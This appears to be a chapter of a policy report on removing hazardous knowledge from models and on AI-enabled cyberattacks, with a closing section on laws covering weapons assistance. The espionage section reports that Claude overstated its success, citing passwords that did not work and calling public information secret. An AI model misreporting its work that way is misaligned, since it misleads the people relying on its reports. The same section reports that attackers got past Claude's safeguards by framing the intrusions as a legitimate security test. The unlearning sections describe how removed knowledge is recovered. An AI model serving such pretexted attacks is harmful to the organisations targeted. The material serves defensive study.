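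## Removing private or dangerous information from models

Refusal training and filters on a chatbot's answers leave private and dangerous information stored in the model's weights. Developers can instead try to change what the model stores. Data filtering removes documents before training. Differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one record during training. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it can no longer answer questions on a chosen subject.

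### Differential privacy

A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one record barely changes which model is likely to come out. The standard definition is an inequality:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here Pr means probability, *M* is the training procedure, which includes random noise, and *D* and *D*′ are any two sets of training data that differ in a single record. *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would output a certain telephone number. The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (*ε*) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of a result, and delta (*δ*) allows a very small further increase. Lower values of both mean stronger privacy.

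Suppose training without a woman's record has a one in a million chance of producing a model that recites her telephone number. If *ε* is 2, e^*ε* is about 7.4, so including her record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus *δ*.

The usual way to achieve this is to limit how much the model can learn from any one text. For each text, the training program calculates how to change the parameters to predict that text better, and shrinks the change if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds up the changes from a large batch of texts, adds random noise and updates the model. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of texts, because they all push the parameters in roughly the same direction, but the noise mostly hides the effect of a telephone number that appears in only one.

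The protection weakens quickly when a fact appears in several records. For *k* records, the multiplier grows from e^*ε* to e^(*kε*). With *ε* at 2, it is about 55 for two records and about 1.2 million for seven. If the woman's number appears in seven records, the one-in-a-million chance could in theory rise to certainty. The real risk may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer limits it.

Differential privacy therefore can't remove weapons knowledge. A laboratory technique that appears in a hundred papers and textbooks is treated in training like any other general knowledge, which the method is designed to let models learn safely. Differential privacy would limit what a model learns from a dangerous detail that appears in only one paper, but it would do the same to every useful detail that appears only once. It also doesn't prevent a model from inferring personal traits from text a user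 gives it.

### VaultGemma

In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning (further training) with differential privacy "has been limited to small models". They thought no one had yet shown that the method could train a language model from scratch on large amounts of web text. Google did this in 2025 with a one-billion-parameter model, described in *VaultGemma*. It was then the largest model with public weights trained from scratch with differential privacy. Applying the method only during fine-tuning would have left the original web data unprotected.

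Google guaranteed an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most about one in nine billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each person. The guarantee treats repeated copies of a sequence as separate records, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. A person whose details appear on many web pages therefore gets much less protection than a single sequence does.

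Google tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and comparing its continuation with the next 50. It detected no memorised text, but had detected some in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test fits the per-record guarantee but probably misses the sequences most likely to be memorised. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so repeated text should be tested separately.

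The noise made VaultGemma much less useful. It answered 11% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and 6% for the largest version of GPT-2. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of longer answers, and on scientific topics VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. But some loss of accuracy is to be expected, since the noise hides rare facts whether they are private or merely obscure.

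Sinha and McKenna (2025) add in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the noise makes training less stable. The 2022 judgement was too pessimistic about training from scratch, but it is still partly right about model size, because VaultGemma has fewer parameters than GPT-2, released in 2019.

### From deletion requests to weapons

Machine unlearning also began with privacy. European and Californian laws gave people rights to have their data deleted, even though companies might already have trained models on it. The surest way for a company to comply is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch, but this is far too expensive to repeat for each request. Researchers looked for cheaper ways to adjust the finished model so that it would behave as if it had never been trained on the record. Most of the early methods removed particular examples or facts.

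In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to whole areas of dangerous knowledge. The released Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be an information hazard. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that an expert considered sensitive. To test the proxy, the team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. Models scored about the same on those as on the public questions,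 both before and after unlearning, so the proxy seems to work reasonably well. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't show that the model could help someone complete a weapon.

The team's unlearning method, called CUT and also known as RMU, works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers first compared the activations when a prompt described the model as a novice in some subject with those when it described the model as an expert. The difference gave them a direction from expert to novice. They then trained the model further to minimise

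*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain).

The forget term is small when the model's activations on hazardous papers have moved a set distance in the novice direction, and the retain term is small when its activations on ordinary Wikipedia text have not moved. The number *α* sets how much weight the retain term gets in training.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
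|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Both models' scores fell close to chance on the hazardous subjects, and the models lost little general knowledge on average. But their scores dropped sharply on the general test's questions about virology and computer security, including introductory material that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

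### Whether unlearning lasts

Li and colleagues found some evidence that unlearning had removed the knowledge from the model. Simple programs trained to read answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak that had quickly worked on the original model produced only gibberish from the unlearned one after more than seven hours.

Later work was much less encouraging. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on a model that had scored 64.4% on a biology test before unlearning. After unlearning, researchers with access to the model's internals raised its score to 64.7% without changing any weights. They concluded that unlearning, like ordinary refusal training, mostly hides knowledge without removing it.

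Further training has a similar effect. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, and none prevented a model from relearning the biology. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Zephyr model treated with RMU regained about 28 percentage points. Such gains don't always mean hidden knowledge has come back. Another method in the same evaluation had damaged Zephyr so badly that retraining raised its general score from 26% to 55%, so part of the model's gain came from recovering its ability to answer questions.

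O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A person who knew no biology but was good at tests could beat both unlearned models. Their low scores, together with the gibberish, suggest that the method disrupted how the models processed the subject rather than turning them into well-functioning novices.

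Newer methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had unlearned equally well and found that its method reduced relearning but did not eliminate it. Unlearning is also more useful when a company keeps the weights secret, because outsiders then cannot inspect the model's internals and can retrain it only if the company sells that service. Once the weights are public, a developer should assume that someone will try to reverse the unlearning.

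### Filtering before training

An attacker should be able to recover less about a subject if the model never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the main dataset, passed immediately. In the second stage, a small classifier could read the rest and decide which to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

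The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the main dataset. Some of those documents were certainly harmless biology. When the researchers used the classifier on the smaller, higher-quality dataset for the last stage of training, it cleared almost half of the flagged documents.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They scored no better than chance on a version of the biology questions that prevented guessing from the list of options. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred. This attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the result doesn't show what a well-funded group could do with more time and data. The models were also weak by 2025 standards. O'Brien and colleagues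 stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached about 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

They also tried adding false documents about biological threats, in the hope that a model trained on them would be safer than one that simply lacked the information. It didn't work, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspected that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

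Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score documents for harmful CBRN content, removed those above a threshold and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the points above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8. Performance on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly.

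A fall of 2.9 points is hard to interpret because the unfiltered model was already fairly close to guessing. The study also shows that choosing a filter is difficult. The most accurate classifier in preliminary tests was a large model that cost too much to run on all the data. When the researchers used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without a filter. They suggest that the artificial documents used to compare classifiers did not resemble real training data closely enough.

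A finer filter can remove individual tokens and keep the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering multiplied the computing power needed to learn medicine by about 7,000, and the model kept its abilities in related fields. Filtering reduced medical knowledge more in larger models than in smaller ones. That is encouraging, though the largest model in the study was far smaller than commercial ones.

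The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It also warns about cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality. Outsiders can't easily tell how well commercial filters work. OpenAI said it had filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the training data of an open-weight model it released in 2025. But Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

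### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a language model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Its developers made the weights public but excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model was consequently poor at predicting the genomes of such viruses. Its predictions about how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

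The exclusion left useful abilities intact. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how scientists have used Evo 2 to help design viruses that infect bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

Outsiders have partly reversed the exclusion. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on publicly available genomes of human viruses. The model then made somewhat better predictions about viruses absent from both the original and the added training data. On one such task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.59, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues withheld their code and some of their methods because they considered them an information hazard.

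Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe similar experiments in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. A little further training restored some of the filtered ability, and the model's internal activations held relevant information even without that training. One likely reason is that all life shares much of its biology, so a model can learn something about human viruses from other genomes. But the predictions remained too weak for reliable misuse, and on one task their correlation with the true values was only about 0.2.

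Filtering thus protected Evo 2 less than it protected the text models in *Deep Ignorance*, although the tests were too different for a direct comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) noted that nobody had yet established how the durability of filtering changes with the size of biological models. It aimed to measure this by training protein models of several sizes on differently filtered data.

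### Restricting access to pathogen data

Black and colleagues could retrain Evo 2 because the viral genomes were public. A developer can leave data out of a model's training, but it can't stop others from training the model on that data later. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control the most dangerous data before it reaches any developer.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers basic genetic and structural data on viruses that infect eukaryotes. Level 2 covers data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads, for viruses that threaten animals, and Level 3 covers the same kind of data for viruses that threaten people. Level 4 covers data on altered human viruses that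 are more dangerous than the known natural forms. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow range of biological data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the proposal to the rules for sensitive health records.

At the lower restricted levels, a data provider might check users' identities, keep logs or limit how much anyone can download. The most sensitive data would stay in a secure computing environment. Approved researchers would send in their programs, and only checked results could leave. A model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay there too. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such environments for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

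This would provide the controlled channel that the US biosecurity board lacked when it reviewed the bird flu papers. It could also make publishing a model's weights safer, since an attacker would have trouble finding the data needed to restore a filtered ability.

The proposal applies to newly created data, so genomes that are already public would stay public. It also assumes that a model can't become dangerous without data on how viruses behave. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and spread, and that the levels would need revision if this approach works well enough.

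Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exception is sensible, but someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and rapid sharing may matter most before that decision is made. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that American biological data, including data on pathogens, is already too scattered and hard to combine. Judd also proposes a system of managed access, so openness and control may conflict less than they seem to if the same system makes data easier for approved scientists to use.

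### Lost usefulness and recovered facts

Removing knowledge from a model takes it away from all its users. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning computer security may harm defenders as much as attackers, and Black and colleagues warn that weakening a biological model's knowledge of viruses could hinder vaccine design. The harm is easy to underestimate because general tests contain few questions on the affected subjects, so a model can lose most of its knowledge of virology with little change in its average score.

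A company could offer two models, one without the dangerous knowledge for the public and a full version for vetted virologists and security specialists. This preserves most of the benefit if the vetting is quick and fair, but a student or a small laboratory in a poor country may struggle to qualify. The company must also protect the full model's weights, because someone could steal them and the dangerous information they contain.

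Removing dangerous information can also make a model harder to control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites evidence that models trained on less of the undesirable material can be harder to teach to refuse requests about it correctly. Developers may therefore have to choose between removing dangerous knowledge from a model and keeping its ability to recognise dangerous questions.

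The most serious limitation is that a model can use information it never stored. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards the researchers tested withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. In 2026, many assistants can search the web for such text.

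O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little when it only finds something its user could have found with the same search tool. This argument is persuasive for facts on the first page of results, but less so for the obscure technical sources that worried OpenAI when it tested GPT-4. Filtering removes the stored facts but leaves the ability to read and explain a scientific paper, which is a large part of why people use these models.

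A strong model may be able to work out a missing step from general chemistry and biology without searching for it, and a developer could hardly filter out those subjects without ruining the model for science. The filtering experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because they used small models that had not been trained to reason through long problems. Private facts are different because a model cannot work out a stranger's telephone number from general knowledge, so removing the only record of it can work even if the model is very capable.

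The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dual-use knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that the model could use only when answering trusted users. The company could then correct the database or withdraw someone's access without retraining the model.

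## From explaining cyberattacks to carrying them out

Filtering can keep a fact out of a model, but it is much less effective against a model that can work out how to break into a computer by trial and error. In its 2021 taxonomy, DeepMind anticipated models that would help people write malware. By late 2026, people with little technical skill were using agents (programs in which a language model operates other software) to search for weaknesses, break in and copy data.

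### What GPT-4 could do

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, security specialists tested how much it could help with cyberattacks. When they supplied background on a company's employees, the model drafted realistic phishing emails, but it did poorly at identifying whom to target. It could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough to fit in a prompt, but it was poor at building exploits, which use such flaws to break in. OpenAI judged it no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws or finding a way through a network.

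A person had to act on all of this help. Somebody had to send the phishing email, and somebody who could already program had to turn the explanation into an attack. The explanation was an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but the email, like GPT-2's fake text, was not.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the attackers got into a few of them. They had told the model that it was helping with a legitimate security test. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, an account of the campaign by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the model mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, moved from one machine to another and analysed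 the intelligence it found.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only about four to six important decisions in each campaign. Outsiders could not check the 80% to 90% figure. It is also a poor measure of how much the model added, because ordinary scanning software can do most of the work in an attack while people make the few important decisions.

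Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new as Anthropic suggested. They pointed out that the attackers had relied on familiar tools, and that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces other defenders would need to look for the same intruders. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its success, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. These errors slowed the attackers, much as GPT-4's false answers about weapons would have slowed anyone who relied on them.

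### Thresholds, ratings and restricted release

OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework has High and Critical levels for cyberattacks as well as for weapons. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. These levels mostly describe what the model can do by itself, whereas the weapons thresholds mostly describe how much it helps a person.

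Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to its weapons threshold, because it depends on how much a model helps people carry out attacks that cause severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed cyber operations as an area to investigate but set no threshold for them.

The ratings rose quickly. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early warning level for its cyber threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. Six months later, it found preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical.

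The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures this ability more directly. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which it estimated would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so the result applies more to badly defended companies than to well-defended ones.

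Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and to groups that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models. OpenAI also began offering stronger cyber abilities to security specialists whose identity it had checked. Restricted access suits computer security better than pathogens, because the people with access can often remove the danger by fixing the software. But it protects only those who install the fixes, and only until someone releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

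### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

The attacks that alarmed governments in autumn 2026 did not need the strongest models. Many used ARTEX, an agent that anyone could download. It was built for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were misusing it within weeks of its July release.

A November FBI alert (Hays Post, *FBI warning*, 2026) says that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. In one campaign, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX was also reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

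*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described attacks that the agency had seen since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency called the increase in AI-driven attacks "a marked rise" and attributed it largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Compared with people working without such tools, the AI agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run.

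The usual measure of uplift can miss the benefit of attacking more targets. Suppose a familiar attack works against one organisation in 200. Someone who tries 20 organisations a month by hand will break into about one every ten months, while an agent that tries 2,000 a month will break into about ten every month. The chance of success against any one target has not changed, so a trial that compared success rates on a single target would find no uplift.

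On 5 December the FBI widened its warning beyond ARTEX. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI uses the term because of an executive order.

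None of these warnings gives the number of attacks. The FBI named no victims, and Skinner reports only that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. In September, an FBI official had told CyberScoop about "an exponential increase in the use of AI" by criminals and governments. Part of the reported rise may be due to better detection, since victims who have read an alert about ARTEX are more likely to notice it. But agencies in two countries describe the same tools and roughly the same months, so the rise is probably real, although outsiders can't tell how large it is.

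According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the "largely automated" attacks. This matches Anthropic's description of the 2025 campaign, except that the 2026 attackers included people with little skill as well as state-sponsored groups.

### Harm without an answer

A person who uses ARTEX to rob a bank doesn't need to learn anything about the bank's computers, because the agent finds the weakness, exploits it and hands over the money or the files. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers harm from spreading true information, and here hardly any information reaches the attacker. If the same person had followed a chatbot's correct instructions for breaking in, the bank would have suffered the same loss, but the case would clearly be an information hazard.

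Bostrom's definition covers information that enables "some agent" to cause harm. A program that reads about a flaw online and then exploits it might count as an agent, though Bostrom probably had people and organisations in mind. On that reading, publishing a flaw has become more dangerous, because the program can exploit it at once, while many human readers would never have tried.

The code of ARTEX also fits the definition fairly well. Like GPT-2's weights or a blueprint, it is a file that gives anyone who copies it an ability they lacked before. The hazard comes from spreading the tool, and the remedy is to control it, which is hard once people have copies. The original developer took ARTEX down on 8 October, but it continued to spread. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the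 takedown. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

Safeguards designed for a chatbot's answers work less well on an agent's actions. A filter can recognise instructions for making a weapon, but an agent searching a network for weaknesses takes much the same steps whether the network's owner or an attacker sent it. Monitoring a series of actions and checking who the user is can both help, but neither does much about an open model running on the attacker's own computer.

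### Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA

Most attacks in autumn 2026 used known weaknesses, but models can also find unknown ones. Developers can filter the genome of a virus from the training data, but they cannot filter out a flaw that nobody has yet described. Comparing the model with a search engine, the usual baseline, does not help either, because a search engine cannot find a flaw that nobody knows about.

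Google DeepMind's work on RSA in November 2026 is an example of both discovering new methods and using old ones with fewer resources. RSA is a common way to encrypt messages and to sign them, which proves who sent them. Its security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. 1024-bit keys, which use a number of about 309 digits, are obsolete, and most systems have moved to 2048 bits or more.

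In September, researchers showed how to forge signatures for a 1024-bit RSA key without finding the secret key, in an experiment that took five months, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). Two Google DeepMind agents repeated it in less than four days, according to Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and corrected their own errors. One forged signature took the equivalent of 391 years of computing on a single processor core, compared with 1,380 years in the September experiment. Factoring the key directly would have taken at least 500,000 years of the same computing.

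Most of this saving came from better code and better organisation, so it is closer to carrying out a known attack more efficiently than to discovering a new one. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) notes that two factoring records that people had set with AI in September also used an unchanged method, and that AI made the engineering roughly four to eight times as fast. It estimates that factoring a 1024-bit key would now cost about $30 million in computing.

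Google DeepMind's other results contain newer ideas, but they remain calculations. For one common kind of signature, the researchers estimated that a new method would be about 1,600 times as efficient as the old one, but they have not run it on keys of realistic size. A separate paper proposes sharing part of the work when factoring many keys. The preparation costs about as much as breaking one key, and each key then costs about a thirtieth as much. At the estimated $30 million per key, breaking a hundred keys would cost $3 billion separately and about $130 million together. Nobody has yet built a program to test the shared method.

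Google DeepMind published papers on both lines of work, and researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria co-wrote the one on the signature experiment. The researchers tested the forgery on software that imitated a signing device, using a test problem chosen in advance, and reported no attack on a system in use. Antipov does not mention any private warning to the makers of affected devices.

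Openness was reasonable here. The earlier forgery was already public, and an attacker would need huge computing power and a signing system willing to answer about four billion requests. US standards had long ruled out signing with 1024-bit keys but still allowed people to check old signatures. Owners of affected systems can switch to longer keys, which remain secure according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, and the papers give them a reason to switch. But owners of old equipment may be unable to change it quickly, and for them the papers mostly make an attack easier.

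### Findings that the companies withheld

Codebreaking suits AI agents unusually well. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that its goals are exact and its feedback is immediate, whereas a biologist may wait days for an ambiguous experimental result. The paper adds that agents already devise new kinds of attack, though language models without specialised supporting software still get stuck on difficult problems.

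In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a signature method that the US standards agency NIST was considering because it was meant to resist future quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model found the weakness in about 60 hours, working largely by itself. Finding a secret key in the smallest test version would once have taken around 2^64 operations. The new attack takes 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK. The discovery did far more good than harm because it came before HAWK became a standard that people relied on.

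Flaws in methods already in use are harder to handle. In early December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces the advice to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* (Ferris, 2026) reports that both companies said they had found the flaws independently, told the US government and withheld the details. The NSA and two other US bodies said that the findings affected "some cryptography currently in use" but did not say which methods.

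This resembles the US biosecurity board's first advice on the bird flu papers, which was to publish the general conclusion and hold back the details. It also has the same weakness, since anyone who reads the announcement learns that there is something to find. Two companies had already found flaws separately, so others with similar models may well do the same, and secrecy may delay them only for a limited time. But the delay is more clearly useful than it was for bird flu, because the details can do much less damage once organisations have replaced a weak method. Replacing it cannot protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

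The warning also fed rumours on social media that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects much of the web. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence for this, and the US agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The rumours were hard to disprove because the people who knew which methods were affected kept that information secret.

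### Attackers and defenders

Defenders gain from the same abilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

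At the start of November, discoveries of flaws had surged, but officials had not yet seen a matching increase in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. Both statements can be true if the attackers mostly used old weaknesses that their victims had not fixed.

The NCSC still expects attackers to gain more in the short term. David Chismon, a senior technologist there, warned that autonomous defensive systems were not mature enough to rely on. According to the summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), defenders also cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacking agent that fails against one company can try another, while a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network itself causes serious harm.

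The FBI nevertheless recommends that organisations contain intrusions automatically, while still requiring a person to approve payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). This division is sensible because cutting off one suspicious account is easy to reverse, and a defender who waits for a meeting may be too slow to stop an agent that needs less than three hours.

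Martin reports the NCSC's view that "cyber security best practice", such as installing updates and cancelling old access keys, would stop nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. If the NCSC is right, an organisation can remove most of this risk without waiting for AI companies to restrict their models.

But the finding covers only what the agency has seen. The agency describes current attack agents as noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warns that later ones may be stealthier. It might never detect a quieter attack. Good security practice also can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported, though it can limit how far an intruder gets.

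Many organisations have known about these precautions for years without taking them. A forgotten key could once go unnoticed for years, but the NCSC says an agent can now find it in minutes. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Small organisations may need help to use that time, because a local clinic faces the same agents as a bank but may have nobody responsible for installing updates.

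## Weapons assistance in law

Under the companies' voluntary frameworks, each developer decided how much help with a weapon was too much. Governments began writing their own definitions in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed in July 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September and New York's RAISE Act in December. All four cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but they describe that help differently and place different requirements on developers.

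| Text | Help it covers | Harm required | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | A serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or increasing a weapon's impact | Significant effects on the EU, with no number | Assess the risk and proceed only if it is acceptable | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law |
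| SB 53 | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a weapon | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | In force |
| RAISE Act | In the 2025 text, harm "caused or materially enabled by" a model; now close to California's wording | At first 100 people or $1 billion; now close to California's figures | Similar to California's, with faster reporting | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

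### Executive Order 14110

The executive order's definition was close to the researchers' idea of uplift. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be. One example was a model that made it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because safeguards can fail.

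Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their weights and how their models did in red teaming. The order did not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model. A company can't measure uplift before it has a model to test, so the order also set temporary thresholds based on computing power. These were 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

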